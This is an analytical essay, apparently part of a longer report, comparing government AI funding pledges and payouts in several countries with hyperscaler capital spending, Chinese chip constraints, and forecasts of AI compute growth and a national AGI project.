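Tencent's experience in 2025 is good evidence that chips were the tighter limit. In November, the company told investors that its capex for the year would be below its forecast because of the supply of AI chips, and that its strategy hadn't changed (Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*). Its net cash, meaning cash and deposits minus debt, rose from 77 billion to 107 billion yuan over the year. However, its managers said they had enough chips for now, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). The shortage probably affected what Tencent could rent to cloud customers more than its own products.

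ByteDance's plans also depended on supply. Its first budget for 2026 included 85 billion yuan for AI processors, and people familiar with the plan said total spending could rise significantly if the company could buy Nvidia's H200 chips freely.

By 2026 Chinese companies were paying in advance for whatever compute they could get. Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was −69.1 billion yuan, but would have been +16.9 billion without advance payments for compute, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tencent therefore prepaid 86 billion yuan in three months, which a buyer with plenty of suppliers would rarely agree to do.

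Money could still become the limit on AI spending. Alibaba's free cash flow was −44.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and −34.5 billion in the third. It had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, according to its *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), so it could continue at that rate for about three years. Morgan Stanley also estimates, according to NextFin News, that Chinese cloud companies earn 13–20% a year on their AI investment, compared with 25–50% for North American ones, partly because they pay more for hardware.

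In November 2026 the United States tightened the supply of chips again. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and large data centres need one to sell substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's next model would take longer to train. But Tencent expected Chinese chips to be enough for inference, which makes up most of its cloud business.

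Alibaba's response is the most direct evidence of how chip supply affects a budget. Three days after the new rule, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its goal of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and that its capex might fall somewhat as a result (钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). Alibaba's customer demand and cash had changed little in those three days. Wu also said that Alibaba would invest more aggressively in Chinese chips, and that its heaviest investment would come in 2027 and the first half of 2028. The new controls may therefore reduce Alibaba's long-term spending and shift more of it to Chinese suppliers.

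## What did governments promise, and how much was delivered?

Governments outside China also promised large sums for AI, first after AlphaGo and again after ChatGPT. Much of the money came late or not at all. More than five years after publishing its AI strategy, Germany had paid out less than 40% of its pledge. Britain dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects less than a year after announcing them, but it finished one of the world's most powerful supercomputers in under two and a half years.

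A pledge can fail at several points. The finance ministry has to find the money, the legislature has to approve it, a department has to sign contracts, and suppliers have to deliver the equipment to a building with enough power. Years may pass after the announcement before an audit or an answer to a parliamentary question shows how much was spent.

### South Korea after AlphaGo

Within days of AlphaGo's match in March 2016, South Korea's government said it would spend 1 trillion won (then about $840 million) on AI by 2020, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. The main project was a research centre that Samsung, Hyundai Motor, Naver and three other companies would set up. Each company planned to contribute about 3 billion won, so together they would add less than 2% to the government's figure. The government would support the centre only after the companies had created it.

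As with China's plan, AlphaGo probably affected the five-year programme's timing and publicity more than its content, since officials can't prepare such a programme in a few days.

Later plans make it hard to trace what happened to the trillion won pledged in 2016. In May 2018, with two years of the first plan still to run, the science ministry announced 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure by 2022, OpenGov Asia reported. The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) earmarked 1.7 trillion won for 2020 alone, 50% more than in 2019. That exceeds the 2016 pledge, but it covers data and networks as well as AI. Widening the category in this way can make a government appear to have more than kept its promise, even if it never spent the original sum on AI.

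### Germany's strategy of 2018

Germany published its AI strategy in November 2018 and planned to spend €3 billion by 2025. In December 2020 it raised the figure to €5 billion. In 2024, answering a question from opposition members of parliament, the federal government reported that it had budgeted €3.5 billion, of which it had paid out €1.97 billion and committed another €1.04 billion (Bundesregierung, 2024). Of the roughly €3 billion not yet paid out, about half had never entered a budget, and the other half was budgeted but unspent.

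Payments had sped up by then. The AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2023) complained that Germany had spent only €1.28 billion by May 2023, and that it had more trouble carrying out strategies than writing them. The association lobbies for more funding, but its figure fits the official one. The two figures imply that payments rose from about €24 million a month between 2019 and May 2023 to about €69 million a month over the next ten months. Researchers and companies have to apply, win a grant and do some of the work before they receive most of the money, so a slow start doesn't mean the rest will never be paid.

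The German government also reported a different total of €1.54 billion for AI investment in the 2022 and 2023 budgets. This seems to include AI projects in ordinary research and ministry budgets, whereas the €1.97 billion counts only the additional money for the strategy. The government could clearly assign less than half of the €1.54 billion to research, infrastructure, professorships or support for smaller companies.

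### Britain's cancelled supercomputer

Britain wanted an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations per second, about 50 times as many as its national supercomputer, ARCHER2. Officials first drafted a business case in 2019, according to a timeline published by the Foundation for Science and Technology. In March 2023 a government review recommended starting at once so that the machine would be ready by 2026. That month the finance minister announced £900 million for an exascale computer and AI research computing. In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh as the site.

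A new Labour government shelved the Edinburgh computer project in August 2024. The project accounted for £800 million of planned spending, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The government also withdrew £500 million of extra money for the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers and companies can use.

The science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated money to it (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024). He had an obvious interest in blaming his predecessors. But the University of Edinburgh had already built a £31 million facility for the computer, according to Times Higher Education.

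The new government cancelled the unfunded promises but kept £300 million for the AI Research Resource that was already funded, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. That £300 million was only 19% of the £1.6 billion that ministers had promised for the two programmes.

In June 2025 the same Labour government announced £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. The money covers construction, five years of operation and a reserve for unexpected costs, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026). The auditors expect the machine to start in December 2027 and to reach exascale speed only in the best case. ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, is due to close in November 2026. That would leave Britain without a national supercomputer for at least 13 months, though smaller systems should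 fill part of the gap.

EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reported that builders completed the frame of the Edinburgh building in September 2026. The computer is due to start four years and nine months after the 2023 announcement. Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government also presented £750 million for a national AI supercomputer as a new allocation. This is the same amount as the Edinburgh funding, so the two are easy to confuse.

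### The British computers that now run

The AI Research Resource shows that a government can move fairly quickly once it has the money. It started with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In July 2024, Isambard-AI was still under construction and Dawn had about 400 chips available to early users, according to a written answer to Parliament from technology minister Kanishka Narayan. A year later, Isambard-AI was running 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn was running 1,024 Intel chips.

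Isambard-AI launched 28 months after the 2023 announcement. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre, which is far bigger, opened 34 months after the company warned investors about its budget. xAI's Colossus 1, also far bigger, was running ten months before Isambard-AI launched.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) cites an evaluation by the consultants London Economics that called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. The government commissioned the evaluation, but there is other evidence that the computers are useful. People at 43 universities have run 414 projects on them, so they haven't stood idle like many of China's local data centres. Demand is already starting to strain capacity because the government has begun to offer computing time to start-ups.

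The next stage is much harder. Britain's AI computing capacity grew from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) sets a target of 420 by 2030, which would require capacity to double about every 14 months. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make Dawn six times as powerful, according to techUK's *UK AI Innovation boost as government invests £36m into making Cambridge supercomputer* (2026). In April, Dawn and Isambard-AI still had the same number of chips as at launch. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking within a year because other countries and companies kept building.

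### Canada's compute package

Canada's April 2024 budget promised C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. The industry department's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides this into up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies rent compute.

The rental fund has got furthest. It pays up to half of a company's cloud bill, or up to 80% if the supplier is Canadian. The fund opened in March 2025, closed its first call for proposals that July and announced its first C$66 million in awards the following May. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026) reports that it had committed more than C$118 million to 89 companies by November 2026. That is 39% of the original C$300 million, and some of the committed money may still be unpaid. Demand was so far above the budget that the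 government added C$700 million in 2026.

The rental fund made its first awards 25 months after the budget, even though renting should be the fastest way for a government to provide compute, because it doesn't have to build anything.

The public supercomputer is further behind. ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* offers a university or non-profit group about C$890 million to build and run it. Applications closed in June 2026. The winner must plan to provide significant service within 18 months of selection, according to BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer*. If the government chose a winner at the end of 2026 and the builder met that deadline, researchers would get the computer in mid-2028, more than four years after the pledge.

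Canada also promised C$15 billion in loans and equity for data centres in December 2024. That programme never launched, as The Logic reported.

### Larger totals since 2025

South Korea's newer plan is far larger than its 2016 pledge. In June 2025 the science ministry planned to invest just over 16 trillion won in AI over five years, including funding for 50,000 advanced AI chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*. The chip target is easier to check than the money because deliveries can be counted. At $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, or roughly 2.2 trillion won, so most of the 16 trillion must be for other spending.

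Nine months later the headline figure had grown to 50 trillion won over five years, with 10 trillion of it in 2026 (Asia Business Daily's *Government to Foster 'K-NVIDIA'*). The new figure includes semiconductors, and the 2026 money comes from the National Growth Fund, which plans to invest at least 150 trillion won of public and private money (the Associated Press of Pakistan's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*). The increase therefore doesn't mean that South Korea tripled its AI budget. A fund that takes stakes in companies can also get some of its money back, unlike a ministry that pays for research.

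The European Union's InvestAI initiative also mixes public and private money. The European Commission announced it in February 2025, aiming to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, its name for very large computing centres. In November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. The planned total for gigafactories had grown by half in 21 months, but the increase doesn't show that any were being built.

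### Pledges and payments

Years in the table run from the pledge to the date of the latest payment figure or to cancellation, or to December 2026 if there is neither. A dash means the cited documents don't give the amount.

| Programme | Amount pledged | New public money within it | Paid out | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2016 | 1 trillion won | – | – | 10.7 |
| Germany, 2018 strategy | €5 billion (after 2020 increase) | €3.5 billion | €1.97 billion | 5.3 |
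| Britain, first AI Research Resource money, 2023 | £300 million | £300 million | £300 million, according to the government | 1.4 |
| Britain, exascale computer and extra AI Research Resource money, 2023 | £1.3 billion | None | None | Under 1 |
| Canada, compute package, 2024 | C$2 billion | C$2 billion | – (C$118 million committed by the rental fund) | 2.6 |
| Canada, data-centre financing, 2024 | C$15 billion | None | None | 0.9 |
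| Britain, Edinburgh supercomputer, 2025 | £750 million | £750 million | – | 1.5 |
| South Korea, 2025 | 16.1 trillion won | – | – | 1.5 |
| Canada, AI infrastructure in Budget 2025 | C$926 million | C$126 million | – | 1.1 |

Comparing the German and Canadian percentages directly would be unfair, because Germany had twice as long to spend. A programme that has paid out little after two years may be on schedule if most of its money is for a computer that arrives in the fourth year. The €1.5 billion that Germany pledged but never budgeted is more worrying, because only a year of the pledge period remained after 2024.

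### Why so much of the money goes missing

Some of the money governments promised wasn't new. Canada's November 2025 budget offered C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that was already in the 2024 plans, according to Signal49's *The Future is Now*. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, calculated that almost 90% of the budget's direct AI funding wasn't new.

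Two days after the budget, Senator Katherine Hay described the money as another C$1 billion on top of the C$2 billion from 2024, and asked how much of the earlier sum the government had used. According to the Senate of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2025), the government's representative cited a general research tax credit and the C$925 million again, then promised to send her the information. Hay had counted the same money twice, and international comparisons based on press releases are very likely to do so too. The European Commission likewise planned to fund its first contributions to InvestAI from existing EU programmes.

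Programmes also look bigger when their budgets cover many years. Canada's C$890 million supercomputer budget runs until 2032–33, four years after the original five-year package would have ended, and works out at about C$127 million a year. In March 2024, India approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for its AI mission over five years. Japan promised more than 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by 2030, including financial support that isn't a grant. Some totals also include running costs, which a company would leave out of its capex. Britain's £750 million, for example, pays for five years of electricity and staff at Edinburgh.

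Governments often also count on private investors. Canada hoped that its C$15 billion would lead to C$45 billion of data centres, with pension funds among the backers. Its 2026 budget takes a cheaper approach and promises Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity, compared with about 300 megawatts of AI data centres in the country now (Scott, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). The government would guarantee a buyer for the compute.

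A guarantee of this kind could help, because builders need large customers before a bank will lend to them, and they prefer a foreign company with good credit to a Canadian start-up. But the government's guarantee, like Nvidia's for OpenAI, costs nothing up front, so its full value should not be counted as public spending. It may also affect who gets the next data centre without increasing the number built, since developers already have more willing buyers than they can serve.

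Money can remain unspent even after a legislature has approved it. From November 2023 to July 2025, Britain's research funding agency didn't let any infrastructure project bring spending forward, although it knew others were running late. The National Audit Office found that the agency was trying to stay within its overall budget and ended up spending £81 million, or 18%, less than planned on its infrastructure fund. The projects covered all kinds of research, but an AI programme has to follow the same rules.

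Delay harms a supercomputer more than it harms most buildings. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late because its new hardware and software needed more testing than its builders had expected. It would have ranked 13th in the world on its original date, but it ranked 22nd when it opened and had fallen to 88th by early 2026. The Edinburgh replacement can start in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a large grid connection. A government that waits can buy better chips for the same money, but researchers have to do without the new machine in the meantime.

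Changes of government are the most visible cause of cancelled pledges. In Britain, the new governing party looked for savings and cancelled projects that had no budget. Canada's C$15 billion scheme disappeared when Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau, although both led the same party. In Germany, the last of the yearly €500 million instalments was in the 2021 budget, and Angela Merkel's government left office that December. This might be a coincidence, since the pandemic had also strained the budget and earlier money was still unspent. New ministers sometimes revive old projects too. Britain did this with a supercomputer in Edinburgh, so its announcements since 2023 add up to £1.55 billion for that one machine.

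### Private money that politicians announced

The largest AI investment announced by a head of government included no new public money. At the White House in January 2025, President Donald Trump presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. They said they would invest $100 billion of it immediately. The government offered help with permits and power. Construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, so part of Stargate was an existing project that had been renamed.

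Stargate also had no single $500 billion fund. Much of the money is committed through contracts, such as OpenAI's with Oracle, which has to build the data centres first, largely with borrowed money. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the first part of the Abilene site was running and that the partners had chosen five more sites. Those sites count as company spending, and adding Stargate to Oracle's capital expenditure would count the same buildings twice.

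The Gulf deals of 2025 are even harder to interpret. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States and the United Arab Emirates $1.4 trillion over ten years, but these totals cover energy, manufacturing and other industries as well as AI. Some of the money also comes from government-owned Gulf funds, so it counts as private investment only from the American point of view. The most specific AI project is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 agreed to build 1 gigawatt of data centres for OpenAI and its partners, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

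The British government counts £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025, presumably almost all of it by companies. The government itself plans to spend at most £2 billion on public compute by 2030. Companies can drop their pledges without parliamentary approval, and no national auditor has to report whether they did.

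## Why did states spend so much less than companies?

Even if governments had paid every pledge in full, they would have spent far less on AI than companies did. In 2025 the American government put about $4.2 billion into AI research, about 1% of what the four hyperscalers spent on capex.

### Public and company spending compared

The federal figures in the table come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). They combine projects that are mainly about AI with the AI part of other computing research.

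| Year | Federal AI research | Four hyperscalers' capex | Company dollars per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.9 billion | $251 billion | 64 |
| 2025 | $4.2 billion (estimate) | $416 billion | 99 |
| 2026 | $2.8 billion (request) | $720–740 billion (forecast) | about 260 |

The last ratio is probably too high, because agencies usually spend more on computing research than the White House requests. If their spending on AI research stayed at its 2025 level, the ratio would be about 170.

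Including government contracts narrows the gap a little. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) looked for new federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had legally committed $7.2 billion under such contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, or about $2.8 billion a year. Adding the annual figure to research spending gives about $7 billion for 2025. Even if only 75% of hyperscaler capex was for AI, companies spent about 45 times as much.

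Contract spending is growing quickly, however. Agencies committed about $34 million a month between January 2022 and September 2023, and about seven times that in the later period. The newer contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion, almost all of it at the Defense Department. But agencies had committed only 8% of that amount and may never spend the rest.

Stanford HAI counted about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in Europe from 2013 to 2024. Britain and Germany accounted for $661 million in 2024, and the hyperscalers spent 380 times as much that year. Contracts leave out most research grants. Germany's AI strategy alone had paid out €1.97 billion by early 2024, about four times the $505 million of German contracts in Stanford HAI's count. If British and German spending in 2024 was also four times the contract total, the hyperscalers still spent nearly 100 times as much.

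### Ownership of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the share of AI supercomputing power owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The rest had mixed ownership or belonged to company projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government.

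Public capacity could have grown throughout this period, but company capacity grew at least eight times as much. The shift toward companies may be even larger, since they publish less about their machines. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Cash and customers

The simplest explanation is that companies had cash to invest and customers to serve. Figures on who owned AI supercomputers support the part about customers. Governments led in 2019, when few people would pay to use one, and companies overtook them as a market developed.

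A lack of cash is a weaker explanation. The American government requested about $181.4 billion for research in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025), and less than 2% of that was for AI. Moving another 5% of the budget to AI would have quadrupled the request for AI research. Governments can also borrow more cheaply than the hyperscalers or Oracle, which were running short of cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that these companies' capital spending would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

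### Access without ownership

A government that can rent AI models has less reason to build its own. Two arrangements in 2026 let the US government use or review companies' AI without having to buy a data centre. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In June President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a security review of up to a month before release, Newsday reported.

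But a supplier can refuse, as Anthropic did earlier in 2026 when it wouldn't allow the Pentagon to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to Denford and colleagues. The Pentagon also asked Congress for computers of its own, which suggests that renting didn't give it everything it wanted.

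### Slow budgets

Government budgets take a long time to change. In early June 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to adopt AI quickly. Later that month it asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, mostly for defence, but none of it was specifically for the AI software that the orders required. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that the military buys most such software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran had drained them. Lackey has an interest in the outcome because his employer sells AI planning software to the military, but the missing money is still an example of a budget lagging behind policy.

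The same request also shows that the White House can ask for money quickly, since it came less than four months after the war began. Slow budgeting can't explain the research figures either. American agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, so they could have accounted for ChatGPT in the 2025 budget. Funding for AI research rose by only 7% that year, and the White House then proposed cutting it by a third.

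### Doubts about the technology

Officials may not have believed that AI would be useful to them. Denford and colleagues found AI contracts at only 28 of the 441 federal agencies in their data, and 87% of the suppliers had just one or two. They concluded that the government was still experimenting.

American officials began restricting chip sales to China before ChatGPT's launch, so they probably already thought AI was important. But they could have seen it as a serious military threat while doubting that it would help their own departments.

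### Voters

Politicians had little to gain from paying for AI if voters disliked it. The Next Web (2026) reported survey results showing that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on jobs. A new data centre also employs few people once it is built, and its neighbours may worry about their electricity bills.

South Korea's government announced its AI programme within days of AlphaGo's match, presumably because it expected some credit from voters. Politicians can get credit for an announcement years before anyone checks what they spent. Voters' attitudes may therefore do more to explain why governments spent less than they promised than why they promised less than companies invested.

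Most of the gap probably arose because companies could earn money from customers by building data centres, while governments could use the results for much less than the cost of construction. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", a policy that gives the government no reason to match company spending.

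### Support that spending totals miss

Governments also helped companies build in ways that don't count as AI spending. Tax write-offs may be the largest form of this help. A US law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they start using it.

Suppose a company that pays 21% tax buys $100 billion of servers. Deducting the full cost at once lowers that year's tax by $21 billion, while spreading the deduction evenly over five years lowers tax by $4.2 billion a year. The total saving is the same, so the company gains only by getting the money sooner, which is worth about $1.9 billion at 5% interest.

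Goldman Sachs expected $581 billion of American AI investment in 2026. If two-thirds of that is spent on equipment, immediate write-offs would be worth about $7 billion, as much as the government's yearly research and contract spending. The law added less than this, because the old rules already let companies deduct part of the cost immediately.

Equity stakes are easier to count. In August 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly money it had already promised as grants. With loans, the support is only the interest the borrower saves. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft will buy. If the interest rate is two percentage points lower than a bank's, the reactor's owner saves $20 million a year. A guarantee, like Canada's for computing capacity, may cost the government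 nothing.

Land and permits can be worth more to a builder than a grant because they save time, but they are hard to value and can come with conditions. In June 2026, the House defence spending bill required scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

Export controls also affect how much compute each country has, but they cost the treasury little. They leave more chips for American buyers but take customers away from American chip companies. They are therefore evidence of a government's influence and don't belong in a spending total.

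A generous count for the United States would add $7 billion of tax benefits and the whole Intel stake to $7 billion of direct spending, for a total of about $23 billion. American AI investment would still be about 25 times that total, compared with about 80 times direct spending alone.

### Forecasts of a government project

Some forecasters expect the gap to close once officials understand what is at stake. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. As a precedent, he pointed to early 2020, when officials underestimated Covid for weeks before Congress quickly approved trillions of dollars. He thought the government might work with AI companies as it does with defence contractors, with the companies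 still doing much of the work.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, so it too expected private companies to do much of the building.

The best argument for a government takeover is security. If an AI system could decide a war, no government would want a company to choose who may use it, or to guard it alone against foreign spies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an early example of this. Companies might also run out of money before they reach AGI, and would then need a government to pay for the rest.

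The Manhattan Project is a weak comparison, though, because nobody could sell atomic bombs to the public, so the government had to pay for everything. Companies are already paying to build AI. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, while investment in AI data centres and equipment reached 1.4% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Taking over this spending would also be very expensive for the government, since the hyperscalers' capex for 2026 is about half of the Pentagon's budget request for 2027. A government that wants control over AI can get much of it through contracts, security rules and export restrictions.

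### What the United States had done by late 2026

Trump's Genesis Mission is the closest thing so far to a national AI project. According to Fortune (2025), he ordered the Energy Department and its laboratories in November 2025 to build a shared platform for scientific data, and invited companies and universities to contribute their AI. In the order, he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, but the aim was to speed up science, not to build AGI.

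The companies helped as partners, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed non-binding agreements with the government a month later, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*.

Genesis had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 the White House promised it $5 billion from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while expecting total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Matching the Manhattan Project's peak spending as a share of the economy would cost about $130 billion a year.

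By October the Genesis Mission had selected 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that the latest large awards came to $159 million. In November the mission's director, Darío Gil, said he had been asking Congress for more money for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He also disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

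The Pentagon's plans are much larger. It asked for $29.5 billion in 2027 for the "AI Arsenal", a set of secure data centres and supercomputers that it would own, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. That is only 4% of the hyperscalers' capex for 2026. But at an installed cost of $4.5 million per rack of 72 chips, it would pay for about 470,000 chips, more than 80 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Extra security costs would reduce that number.

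The AI Arsenal depended on a $350 billion defence package that Congress hadn't passed by mid-November. House Republicans had proposed only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate had not voted on a plan before the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the requested money into the ordinary defence budget and highlighted uses including munitions, missile defence, fighter jets and drones (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*).

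Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, and the Pentagon's request and growing contracts are steps in the direction he predicted. But in September 2026 the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A project that resembles defence contracting is therefore much more likely by 2028 than one in which the government pays for most of the compute. Even with the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon would depend on companies for the best models to run on it.

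## How would a future surge in spending differ?

Forecasts of a large government project assume that the biggest increase in AI spending is still to come. One way to check this is to compare Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements of growth in AI computing capacity.

### Davidson's forecast against the record

Davidson's central estimate was that the number of chips would grow 22% a year after a wake-up, within a range of 10–40%. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that suppliers add each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That equals 92% a year when compounded continuously, as Davidson's rates are (ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92).

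Better chips account for some of that growth. Davidson put the recent improvement in computing per dollar at about 25%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a historical figure of about 30% a year, which is 26% on his scale. Subtracting Davidson's figure leaves the growth in the number of chips:

92% − 25% = 67%

At that rate, the number of AI chips sold almost doubles every year, while the top of Davidson's range is a 49% rise. The closest match in his evidence is American munitions production in the Second World War, which grew at up to 80% from a low base.

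Davidson's forecast therefore looks much too low, but he was forecasting the production of all chips. He knew that the AI chip market was growing at about 30% and gave this little weight, because AI chips were probably displacing other chips in the same factories. By his figures, AI chips accounted for about $20 billion of the industry's $550 billion. Doubling AI chip sales in a year would therefore have added less than 4% to the industry's total, even if AI chips had displaced no others.

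AI chips can't keep displacing other chips at this pace for long. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the October 2026 quarter ran at an annual rate of $430 billion, nearly four-fifths of the whole chip industry's annual revenue when Davidson wrote. High prices inflate that comparison, but AI chips are no longer a small part of the industry. As their share rises, their growth must slow toward that of total chip production.

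Price changes also weaken the test. Davidson treated improvement per dollar as improvement per chip, but the two differ when chips become more expensive. The Nvidia chip that Cahn described had 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor at a 25% higher price, so performance per dollar doubled. If such a chip appeared every two years, performance per chip would grow at 46% a year, but performance per dollar at only 35%. Subtracting 46% from 92% leaves 46% for growth in the number of chips, only slightly above Davidson's range.

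The result also depends on how capacity is measured. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The same subtraction applied to that figure leaves 94%, but the period includes the exceptional growth of 2023. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. How much of the growth comes from better chips therefore depends on what people use them for.

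### Whether the wake-up has happened

Davidson meant his rates to apply to a world making every effort to produce chips, so the test counts against him only if the wake-up has already happened. There are three ways to interpret the record on this question.

Companies and analysts may have already realized in 2023 how much AI was worth. The best evidence is the break in Nvidia's sales trend that year. Growth in new capacity has also slowed since then, from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, as expected when supply runs short. But companies and analysts kept underestimating AI budgets for three years, which is hard to explain if they already knew AI's worth.

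The wake-up may be partial. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expected the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries to wake up. Technology leaders have clearly acted, but the American government still spends far less than they do. A partial wake-up fits the record best, but the claim is hard to disprove because some important government or company will always be holding back.

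The wake-up may also not have happened yet. Davidson expected investment to rise as quickly as possible after the wake-up until it reached trillions of dollars a year, and spending hasn't reached that level. Customer demand and rivalry could explain the growth so far, in which case a true wake-up would add to it. But AI chip production is already growing faster than Davidson thought a whole industry could manage, so a late wake-up might raise prices a lot and the supply of compute only a little.

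### How far spending could still rise

Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In Davidson's model, yearly spending on compute can rise to 10% of world output. He started from the roughly 60% of output that pays for human work, since AI doing similar work might account for a similar share. He then reduced this to 10%, partly because running AI has other costs and partly because people might pay less for AI than for human workers. A figure of 30% also appears in his text, apparently left over from an earlier draft.

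Spending could therefore grow about tenfold relative to the world economy before it reached his ceiling. If its share of output grew at 19% a year, the rate in Davidson's model, this would take

ln 10 / 0.19 = 12 years

At 40% it would take just under six years. If spending kept growing by 70% a year while world output grew by 5%, it would take less than five.

The fastest of these paths is unlikely unless the world becomes much richer. Epoch AI argues that the leading labs will eventually use so much of the world's compute that their share can't grow much further, and their compute can grow only as fast as total compute production. For their compute to keep quadrupling every year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, even as chips improved. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

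### What the spending implies about expected growth

Companies that spend this much presumably expect a large return. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this idea to infer how productive the companies think AI has become.

They start with the $155 billion that the four hyperscalers and Oracle invested in 2022. They assume that equipment lasts four years and that this spending only replaced what wore out, so the companies must have owned about $620 billion of it. They then add up actual and expected investment from 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to productivity. After a jump in productivity, companies build up to the new level in one year and then replace a quarter of their equipment in each of the next three. The size of the jump is therefore

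(2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7

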